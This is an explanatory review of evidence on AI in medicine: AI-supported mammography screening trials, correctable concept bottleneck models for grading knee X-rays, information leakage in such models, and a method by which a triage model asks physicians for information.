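The German PRAIM study was bigger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose case by case whether to use viewing software with AI from Vara. The software tagged about 57% of mammograms as "normal". If a radiologist found nothing wrong in one of the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety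 net" alert pointed to the suspicious area and prompted a second look. A mammogram counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the software.

The table combines results from PRAIM and two MASAI reports, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The PRAIM rates are statistically adjusted.

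| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | not reported | not reported |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 | at least 2 | at least 2 |

In MASAI, radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed (772 with AI and 765 without). Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists, but assuming a rate of 50 mammograms an hour, they calculated that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work across the first 80,000 women.

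Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, did not rise when most women's mammograms were read by one person instead of two. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20, so the result counts as "non-inferior". A press release carried by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, credits AI with a 12% reduction. The trial can't support that, since the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

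Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found, did rise significantly, from 73.8% without AI (262 of 355) to 80.5% with it (338 of 420). About two thirds of that rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and about a third from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If each extra cancer would otherwise have appeared within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of the extra cancers may be tumours that the next screening round would have caught anyway, and finding those early may still help. Others might never have caused problems, so treating them would be a harm of screening. Hernström and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. Results from the next round would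 help to show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

The PRAIM figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before choosing which viewer to use, and some read the tagged mammograms with the AI software and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues then gave more weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and how the software had tagged them. After this adjustment, the AI group had the lower recall rate, and the researchers found no sign of remaining bias. The adjusted increase in cancers found, 17.6%, agrees with the increase in MASAI, which was randomised and so didn't need this kind of adjustment.

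### How much of the gain came from routing

In both studies the radiologists saw the software's output as well as the images, so the software advised them as well as directing their work. MASAI's radiologists saw the score from the start. After a first look, they could turn on marks around suspicious spots, each with its own score. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists, and expected them to be slower to recall a woman with a low score and more alert when the score was high.

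Routing alone probably can't explain a 29% increase in cancers found. It removed the second reader for more than nine in ten women, and the evidence on double reading suggests that this would miss a few cancers. The scores and marks are a more likely cause. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, gives this some support. Its radiologists first read the mammograms without seeing any AI results, and the software then sent suspicious cases to a consensus meeting. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. But the two studies used different software, which could also explain some of the gap.

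In PRAIM, the safety net's alert appeared for 2,233 mammograms that a radiologist had just judged unsuspicious. The radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, which make up about 12% of all those found in the AI group.

Radiologists also often rejected the software's advice. MASAI's instructions were to recall any woman whose score was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 39% of these women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group.

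These rejections were overrides. A radiologist who could see that a marked spot was a harmless scar could not enter that fact and get a new score for the mammogram. Neither study had a group in which readers could correct the model's findings, so the results don't show whether correction would have worked better than routing.

### Leaving some mammograms unread

The largest savings would come from letting the software clear women without any radiologist. Neither study did this, but both give an idea of what would happen. Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by score among the first 80,000 women in the trial:

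| Score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 mammograms they read with scores of 1 to 7. If nobody had read these mammograms, the AI group's remaining workload would have dropped by about two thirds, and screening would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers.

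PRAIM supports the same conclusion. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. In that recalculation, the AI group still found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, its recall rate was 15% lower, and the reading workload fell by 56.7%.

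Both calculations probably make leaving mammograms unread look a little safer than it is, because they can count a cancer as lost only if radiologists found it. Those radiologists knew that the software had rated these women low-risk. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds for an untagged one. A radiologist who expects to find nothing may overlook a tumour, which then shows up only as an interval cancer or in a later screening round. PRAIM's researchers planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

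A score based on images also leaves out what the woman reports. In MASAI, symptoms such as a lump led to about 15% of recalls in the AI group, and to about a quarter of recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 in the first 80,000 women. This is the hidden information that Nalisnick and colleagues describe, but screening staff can easily collect it by asking about symptoms at the appointment, and can send every woman who reports one to a radiologist, whatever her score.

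Rare errors are also hard to count. MASAI needed about 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. A programme that stopped reading low-scoring mammograms would need more women to detect a smaller increase. It could get results faster if radiologists read a random sample of the unread mammograms, as Nash and colleagues suggest for chest X-rays. But with one cancer in 5,000, even a sample of 50,000 would contain only about ten that a radiologist would find.

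### New clinics, new software and the decisions of 2026

A threshold that works in one clinic may send the wrong number of mammograms to radiologists in another. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of mammograms a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a more serious case. Researchers first tested Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where using it in place of the second reader would have cut reading time by 32%. They then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed so much from the old that the thresholds needed resetting.

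Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a commercial product on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more of these cancers would go to two readers after the update. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the update wouldn't have provided a second reader for more of the cancers that radiologists had missed.

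Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. England is running another trial first. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that the trial, called EDITH, had begun recruiting. It will invite nearly 700,000 women over three years at a cost of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). EDITH tests AI as the second reader, so it should provide better evidence about replacing one radiologist than about leaving mammograms unread by any radiologist.

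The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. The Irish Times reported in *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) that Ireland's health service is exploring AI for screening partly because it is short of radiographers. However, radiographers take the images, so a system that decides who reads a mammogram does not save them time.

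## A knee X-ray model whose intermediate findings a doctor can change

In the breast screening studies, radiologists could reject the software's advice, but they couldn't change one of its findings and get a new score. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model that grades knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray and allows this kind of correction. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can enter the spur and the model recomputes the grade.

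The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of single knees, from 4,172 participants with the necessary basic data. Radiologists had graded each knee on a standard severity scale, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels, 0 to 3. Radiologists had also scored individual findings, and ten of these became the model's concepts. Five concepts describe each side of the knee: narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs on the thigh bone, bone spurs on the shin bone, and hardening of each of those bones.

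The model has two parts. The *concept encoder*, g, takes the image x and predicts the ten findings, ĉ = g(x). The *label predictor*, f, takes those ten numbers and computes the grade, ŷ = f(ĉ). The ten numbers are called the "bottleneck" because the image can affect the grade only through them.

Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the predicted findings are from the radiologists' findings, and the task loss measures how far the predicted grade is from the radiologists' grade. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

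- *Independent* training fits g to the X-rays and f to the radiologists' own findings. The label predictor receives g's predictions only once the model is in use.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to the errors g tends to make.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. A small λ lets g distort the findings if that improves the grade.

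The researchers also trained an ordinary network without concepts, and repeated the comparison on 11,788 bird photographs. There, the model predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then chooses among 200 species. The table gives the errors before any corrections. The knee error is the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical distance from the right grade.

| Training | Knee error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
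|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For knees, then, the bottleneck cost no accuracy. For birds it cost between two and seven percentage points.

### From a corrected finding to a new grade

A *concept intervention* replaces one of the predicted findings with the expert's value and runs f again. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that f used only three findings and added them up with fixed weights:

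grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spur + 0.3 × hardening

The model predicts 0.4 for narrowing, 0.2 for the spur and 0.5 for hardening. The formula combines these into 0.69, which rounds to grade 1. The radiologist sees an obvious spur and changes its value from 0.2 to 2. The formula now gives 1.59, which rounds to grade 2. The other two findings keep their predicted values, including any errors in them.

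Koh and colleagues use a small neural network to predict the grade from the findings, so the effect of a spur on the grade can depend on the other findings. A doctor may be sure about the spur without knowing how much it should count when the joint space is nearly normal, which is one reason to correct the finding instead of overriding the grade.

Koh and colleagues ran the experiment with a simulated expert instead of a doctor, and this expert always supplied the dataset's label for a finding. Correcting two findings on every knee reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

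The independently trained model had the lowest error once all ten findings were corrected, although it did slightly worse than the others with no corrections. Its label predictor had learned from radiologists' findings, which are what corrections supply. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, corrections slightly increased the error, because the model's "spur" no longer matched what radiologists mean by a spur. They also tried a simpler, linear label predictor, which was about as accurate before corrections but improved less with them, for reasons they could not explain. A hospital therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy without corrections whether corrections will help, so it has to test them too.

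Most of the labels for the findings came from a single radiologist rather than a panel, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They add that showing this would take careful studies with people.

A quirk in the data could also make the result look better than it is. The Osteoarthritis Initiative scored most findings only in people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the zeros treated as correct therefore reflect a person's diagnosis over several years, which a radiologist reading a single X-ray would not know.

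The bird results are harder to apply to medicine. Koh and colleagues used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so an expert who corrects all of them has practically named the species. Yet the bird photographs are the field's most popular test. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, of which 72 used the bird photographs and 6 used the knee X-rays.

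### Choosing which concepts to check

A busy doctor won't check all ten findings on every X-ray. Koh and colleagues corrected the findings in a fixed order. To choose the order, they corrected each finding by itself on a separate set of X-rays, measured how much the grades improved, and ranked the findings by that improvement. The order is the same for every patient, even when the model already has the first finding right.

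A simple way to adapt the order of checks to each case is to start with the concepts the model is least certain about. In an experiment with animal photographs, this improved accuracy faster than checking concepts at random. But the most uncertain finding may hardly affect the model's answer.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tried to find the concepts that matter most to the answer in each case. They trained a few small decision trees to imitate the label predictor. Each case follows a path through each tree, and a path tests at most three concepts. Their method ranks the paths by how differently they affect the competing answers, and the expert checks the concepts on the highest-ranked path first.

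They tested it on bird photographs with altered backgrounds, so that species appeared against different scenery in the test than in training. With the trees, the expert needed to check seven groups of concepts to reach the accuracy that a linear label predictor reached after thirty. But the trees imitated the original model imperfectly, and on the ordinary bird photographs they were right 75.9% of the time before corrections, compared with 79.8% for the original.

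In one of their examples, a model gave five stars to a restaurant review that deserved four, because it had wrongly detected the concept "customer expectations". The trees put that concept in the first group to check, and correcting it fixed the rating. None of the other ranking methods led to a correct rating.

Checking a few concepts can also save a person from taking over the whole case. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this with images of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are valid, so the model had one concept for each. It had to be right on 99% of the boards it labelled and defer the rest to a person.

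On low-resolution images, a concept bottleneck model labelled 58.8% of the boards unaided, compared with 4.3% for an ordinary network. When a simulated person checked up to three concepts on each deferred board, the model labelled 70.6%. The share of work saved, after subtracting the effort of checking, rose from 58.8% to 66.6%. Letting the person check every concept raised the share of labelled boards to 88.5%, but the work saved stayed at 66.6% because of the extra checking.

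Sudoku suits this approach unusually well because each rule is easy to check and the rules fully determine whether a board is valid. In research on emergency triage, the model itself decides whether a missing fact is worth requesting.

### Training models to benefit from corrections

If a label predictor is trained only on predicted concepts, an expert's values can differ from the inputs it was trained on. One remedy is to include some corrections in training. *Concept embedding models*, introduced in 2022, replace each predicted concept with its true value a quarter of the time during training, so the label predictor learns to work with both. A later version adds a loss that explicitly rewards improvement after corrections, but it trains more slowly.

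Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a formal definition of how much a model benefits, which they call *intervenability*:

intervenability = average of (task loss before the correction − task loss after it)

The average covers many cases and many possible corrections. In the worked example, suppose the right grade is 2 and the loss is the squared error. The correction reduces the loss from (2 − 0.69)² = 1.72 to (2 − 1.59)² = 0.17, so it contributes 1.55. A negative average means corrections make the predictions worse overall.

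Laguna and colleagues also found a way to correct networks that were never designed for it. An ordinary network has no output for "bone spur", only thousands of unlabelled internal numbers. Koh and colleagues had shown that a *probe*, a small model trained to read concepts from those numbers, could recover the knee findings, although less accurately than a bottleneck model predicts them. But they did not know how to change the numbers so that only one finding changed. Laguna and colleagues' method has three steps:

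1. Train a probe q on a small set of cases with labelled concepts, so that q(z) predicts the concepts from the network's internal numbers z.
2. When a doctor enters the concept values c′, search for new internal numbers z′ that stay close to z but from which the probe reads c′. The search minimises λ × (mismatch between q(z′) and c′) + (distance between z and z′).
3. Feed z′ into the remaining layers of the network to get the new answer.

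*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* then used intervenability as a training goal and adjusted the remaining layers until such edits improved the answers. In its experiments on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the network predicted whether a film showed any abnormality, with 13 specific findings as concepts. Corrections didn't help the original network, but after the adjustment they helped more than they did in a concept bottleneck model. The adjusted network also ranked films better before any correction, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.79 for the original and 0.77 for the bottleneck model.

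The method is attractive for hospitals because few datasets come with labelled findings. In tests on artificial data, as few as 50 labelled cases were enough for corrections to have a clear effect. However, the chest X-ray task makes corrections look good, because someone who supplies the right value for all 13 findings has almost answered whether there is any abnormality.

Each of these corrections applies to only one case. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2024), David Steinmann and colleagues proposed adding a memory that stores the model's past mistakes with the expert's corrections. When a new case resembles a stored one, the system reapplies the correction. The correction therefore lasts without retraining, but the system may also reapply it to a case that only looks similar.

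### Wrong corrections and missing concepts

The simulated experts described so far never made mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues varied the expert's accuracy in an artificial task: classifying cartoon robots as Glorps or Drents, which differ in body parts such as heads, feet and knees. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The next table shows the percentage that a concept bottleneck model classified correctly when it had all seven relevant concepts.

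| Who corrects | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who is always right | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Expert who is right 80% of the time | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the first correction. With the fallible expert, further corrections undid part of that benefit, probably because they replaced predictions that were already more than 80% accurate. A doctor who goes through the whole list could do worse than one who changes only the finding that most needs correcting.

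The language model was also right about 80% of the time on average, but its corrections made the bottleneck model slightly less accurate. Its mistakes were mostly about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting because the bottleneck model only guessed at it. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the simulated expert's answers about knees with the language model's, the benefit moved from the expert's corrections to the language model's. As with deferral, the person has to be more likely than the model to be right, but here this must hold for the specific finding being corrected, which average accuracy can't establish.

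Developers can also accidentally make corrections less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a developer who believes that knees should never count against a robot being of one type, and who restricts the label predictor to enforce this. The restriction made the model ignore knees, which it could not detect, so its accuracy before corrections rose. But the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2.

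An expert also can't correct a concept that isn't on the list, a limit that deferral doesn't have. In another version of the task, the list named the six foot shapes in the training images rather than the underlying difference between pointy and flat feet. Forty percent of the test robots had other foot shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right about only 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

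### Information hidden in a concept

The number a model computes for a concept can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose a jointly trained knee model gives "spur" a value of 0.90 when a patient has a spur and mild disease, and 0.99 when a patient has a spur and severe disease. Anyone reading the findings sees "spur present" in both cases, but the label predictor can use the difference between the values to separate mild disease from severe. Researchers call this *information leakage*.

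Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's internal value for it, and Y the right answer. There is *task leakage* when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the spur example, suppose that half of all knees have a spur, and that half of the knees with a spur and none of the others have severe disease. A quarter of all knees are then severe, and the uncertainty about whether a given knee is severe is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is a spur leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for knees with a spur and none for the rest, an average of 0.5 bits, so I(C; Y) is 0.31. The decimals show exactly which knees are severe, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 0.81, and the extra 0.5 bits have leaked. The value for one concept can also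 leak information about another, for instance if the decimals for "spur" reveal whether the joint space is narrow.

According to Espinosa Zarlenga, the usual view in the field is that leakage should be eliminated. A correction may erase or alter the hidden information, which makes the effect of the correction hard to predict. In the example, a radiologist who confirms the spur by entering a plain 1 also erases the only sign of how severe the disease is. Leakage also makes the findings a less complete account of how the model reached its answer.

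In the robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues trained one bottleneck model on concept labels produced by image-recognition software instead of accurate ones. Its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing between two types, after an expert who was always right corrected every concept. The researchers then tried replacing the model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, even though no finding that a person could read had changed, because the label predictor had been relying on the decimals.

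### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A list is complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the image X adds almost nothing about the answer Y. Koh and colleagues, for example, dropped eight knee findings, including cysts and calcium deposits, because they were too rare for the model to learn. A model confined to an incomplete list has to ignore useful evidence in the image.

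He measured the loss of accuracy on the bird photographs, using only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck model, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A *hybrid* model identified 73.3%. It has 500 extra unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concepts, so information about the species can bypass the concepts.

Trained in the usual way, the hybrid model hardly improved when an expert corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a term to the training objective. For each training image, the program sets all the concepts to their true values, runs the label predictor, and penalises a wrong answer. Let R stand for the information in the extra numbers. With the standard loss for classification, the lowest average penalty that any label predictor could reach is

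H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The data fix the term H(Y | C), so training can lower the penalty only by raising I(Y; R | C). In other words, it fills the extra numbers with whatever the named concepts leave out.

With this term, the hybrid model kept its accuracy and improved steadily as the simulated expert corrected more concepts. It also seemed to use the concepts much as the model with little leakage did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 inputs, almost as many as the lists from two models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the term, they shared 2.0.

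The proof covers less than the experiments suggest, because it assumes that a correction changes only the named concept and leaves the extra information alone. Training tends to make this true. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that this is because networks favour simple solutions, and reading a concept from one place is simpler than storing it twice. The assumption fails when the hidden information is stored in the concept's own value, like the decimals in the spur example, so leaked information is safer in separate numbers that corrections don't change. In a test on animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, jointly trained models that stored it in the concept's value still lost accuracy as the expert made corrections, even with the added term.

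Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leakage does little to reduce understanding, because a model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its answers anyway, but this seems to understate the loss. If the knee model has no leakage, its grade depends only on the ten findings, so a radiologist who has checked all ten has checked everything that went into it. If the grade also depends on 500 unnamed numbers, those ten checks no longer cover everything. A doctor who has to sign the report might reasonably give up some accuracy to be able to check everything, though probably not the 26 percentage points that separate the two bird models.

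### When corrections stop working on unfamiliar images

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts one of the safety objections to leakage, that it can make corrections fail under distribution shift. He and his colleagues had documented this problem a year earlier in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025), which studied images that differ from the training images but that a person can still read, such as a grainy X-ray. An expert's help should be especially valuable in these cases.

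The trouble comes from the way many newer models represent a concept. For each concept, a concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, and blends them according to the predicted probability. When an expert enters "present", the model uses only the first list. But that list still comes from the image, so if the image is unfamiliar, it can contain values unlike those the label predictor was trained on, and the answer may be wrong even though every concept is right. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*.

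In Koh and colleagues' original design, the image no longer affects the grade once an expert has corrected all ten findings. Each corrected finding becomes a fixed number, so a clear film and a grainy one with the same findings get the same grade.

The researchers tested eight kinds of concept-based model on photographs of birds, animals, objects and faces, to which they added random specks. With a quarter of the bird attributes available, a concept embedding model identified 74.4% of the clean photographs but only 24.1% of those with specks on 5% of their pixels. Even after a simulated expert who was always right corrected every concept, the model was far less accurate on speckled photographs than on clean ones. With the same corrections, the original design was equally accurate on both, although its incomplete list of concepts kept that accuracy low.

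The researchers propose, as a minimum standard, that a corrected model's predictions should be at least as good as the best possible predictions from the corrected concepts alone. A model that falls short would do better if it ignored the image and used only what the expert entered.

Their remedy, MixCEM, divides the representation of each concept into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a part computed from the image:

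representation = fixed part + (1 − H) × image part

Here H is the model's uncertainty about the concept, from 0 to 1. If the model gives "spur" a probability of 0.95, H is 0.29 and 71% of the image part remains; at a probability of 0.5, H is 1 and none of it remains. The design relies on the observation that models tend to be less certain about the concepts in unfamiliar images. Training also includes a loss that rewards correct answers from the fixed parts alone, and randomly drops image parts so that the label predictor learns to predict labels without them.

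MixCEM was about as accurate as concept embedding models on clean images, at worst roughly two percentage points lower. On speckled images, corrections helped MixCEM much more than they helped those models. The largest improvement over a concept embedding model, about 48%, came on the animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts. Results were similar on blurred, shrunken and distorted images. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard but missed it on the objects and for part of the test on faces, where the researchers suspect errors in the concept labels.

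The safeguard depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images, but neural networks can be confident and wrong about them. MixCEM would then keep the image part of the representation, which causes the harm. Even when MixCEM discards that part, it doesn't always recover its full accuracy on unfamiliar images if the list of concepts is incomplete, because it loses the useful leakage too.

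The robot experiments point to a related difficulty. When a concept embedding model processed robots with feet it had never seen in training, its internal numbers still contained the shape of the feet. A probe trained on those robots could identify the shape with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on robots with familiar feet reached only 30% to 90%. Information about the unfamiliar feet had leaked through in a form that the label predictor had never learned to use.

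Finally, an image can be so poor that the expert can't make out the finding either, so she has nothing to enter. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may fail to block all of the harmful leakage in such cases. It may then be sensible to retake the X-ray.

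## Asking the expert for information instead of a verdict in emergency triage

In emergency triage, staff decide which patients need care first. A triage model might receive a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, while the patient tells the physician that her pain began on the stairs and that her father died young of a heart attack. Deferral uses either the model's answer or the physician's, so the decision leaves out either the model's calculation or the patient's account.

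*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called *Learning to Ask*. In selected cases, the system asks the physician for information, and a model computes the answer from that information and its own data. This is a one-case correction that the system initiates. The doctor using the knee X-ray model had to notice the missed bone spur herself, but here the physician only has to answer when asked.

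Pugnana and colleagues point out that the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine variables to estimate the risk to patients bleeding in the digestive tract, doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners. Physicians may consider this information when they decide whom to admit, but it isn't available to an algorithm trained on the nine variables.

### Two facts and four levels of urgency

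A small artificial example in the paper proves that deferral can waste information. In triage terms, suppose a patient's vital signs are either stable or unstable and her history is either reassuring or worrying. The four combinations are equally common, and each calls for a different level of urgency. The model receives only the vital signs, and the physician knows only the history.

| Vital signs | History | Right level | Model chooses between | Physician chooses between |
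|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable | reassuring | routine | routine, soon | routine, urgent |
| stable | worrying | soon | routine, soon | soon, immediate |
| unstable | reassuring | urgent | urgent, immediate | routine, urgent |
| unstable | worrying | immediate | urgent, immediate | soon, immediate |

Each party can rule out two of the four levels and has to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. A routing rule that sees only the vital signs can't improve on this, because whichever party it picks for a patient has a 1/2 chance of being right.

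Routing can do no better than a rule that picks, in hindsight, whichever party was right, which no real system can do. If the two guess independently, both are wrong for ½ × ½ = ¼ of patients, so this rule is right for ¾ of patients, while a model that receives both facts is always right.

The figure of 1/2 depends on the physician guessing at random. If she instead always assumes the vital signs are stable, she is right about every patient whose signs are stable, and the routing rule can send her exactly those patients. The model keeps the unstable patients and gets half of them right, which brings overall accuracy to 3/4. No other way of guessing would raise it further, so routing is still less accurate than combining the facts.

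The loss in this example comes from using one party's answer and discarding the other's, not from asking the physician for a verdict. Her verdict reveals the history, because she says "routine" or "urgent" only when the history is reassuring. A model that received her verdict along with the vital signs could therefore work out the right level every time. Outside the example, a verdict usually reveals much less. "Admit" could mean that the patient takes blood thinners, fainted this morning, or lives alone.

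### A physician who can read the monitor

The proof assumes that the physician decides without the model's information. But a triage physician can normally look at the monitor, and if she knows both facts, she can combine them herself. Deferring a patient to her then gives the right level every time. The proof therefore shows that a system shouldn't keep the two sources of information apart, but not that a model has to be the one to combine them.

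A person should be good at combining facts when they are few and familiar, or when one is so unusual that past cases don't cover it. If a patient mentions that she picked and ate wild mushrooms, a physician can work out that her vital signs mean something different, even without ever having treated such a case. A model can use the remark only if its input form has a place for it and its training data contained enough similar remarks.

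A model should do better when the information is a set of many numbers that must be weighed against one another, or a signal that people read poorly. But training it requires a large set of past cases, each with the model's data, the physician's input in a fixed form, and the right answer. A hospital that records histories as free text might have to collect or convert the physicians' inputs before it could train the model.

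The evidence on how well people combine their own knowledge with a model's output is mixed. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found more breast cancers when they could see the software's scores and marks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

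The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. In the 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues called the benefit of assisting people with AI negligible. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) suggest giving people a signal with fewer levels and setting the cut-offs between levels to allow for people's biases.

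Reduced effort by the physician would be especially harmful in triage, because she contributes the patient's history, which takes effort to collect. If a reassuring score leads her to ask fewer questions, the system loses the information she was supposed to provide. She could avoid this by recording the history before she sees the score.

### A standard model and an enriched one

Learning to Ask has three parts. The *standard predictor*, f, computes an answer from the model's own data, x. The *enriched predictor*, g, computes one from x and the expert's input, h. The *selector*, s, determines from x whether to request h. The expert's input can be a verdict, the expert's stated confidence, an extra test result or a written report. Deferral is the special case in which h is a verdict and g outputs h unchanged.

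Emergency physicians are busy and often interrupted, so Pugnana and colleagues limit requests to a share β of all cases. Their first theorem gives the best selector for any given f and g. For each case, let

benefit = expected loss of f − expected loss of g

The system should request input when the benefit is above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest non-negative value that keeps requests within the budget.

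Suppose five kinds of patient are equally common, and the benefits of asking the expert about them are 0.30, 0.22, 0.10, 0.04 and −0.02. With a budget of 40%, the threshold is 0.10 and the system asks about the first two kinds. With a budget of 90%, the threshold is zero and it asks about the first four. It leaves the rest of the budget unused because the enriched predictor does slightly worse than the standard one on the fifth kind.

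Like the deferral rule, this rule ranks patients by how much asking the physician is expected to help, not by the model's uncertainty. In the four-level example, the expected benefit is 1/2 for every patient, so it doesn't matter which patients the system asks about. Asking about 30% of them gives an accuracy of 0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × 1 = 65%.

The selector has to decide before the physician has said anything, so it can't detect that a particular patient has something alarming to tell. Nalisnick and colleagues identified the same limit in deferral.

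There are two ways to train the three parts:

- *Sequential training* fits g first, on past cases that include the expert's input. It then treats g as the "expert" in an ordinary learning-to-defer method, which trains f and s as a single network.
- *Joint training* fits all three together. The selector produces a weight w between 0 and 1, and the loss for a case is (1 − w) × loss of f + w × loss of g.

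In joint training, each predictor's loss is 1 minus the probability it gives to the right label. If f gives the right label 0.6 and g gives it 0.9, the combined loss is 0.4 − 0.3w. Training therefore raises w, which makes the system more likely to ask about similar cases.

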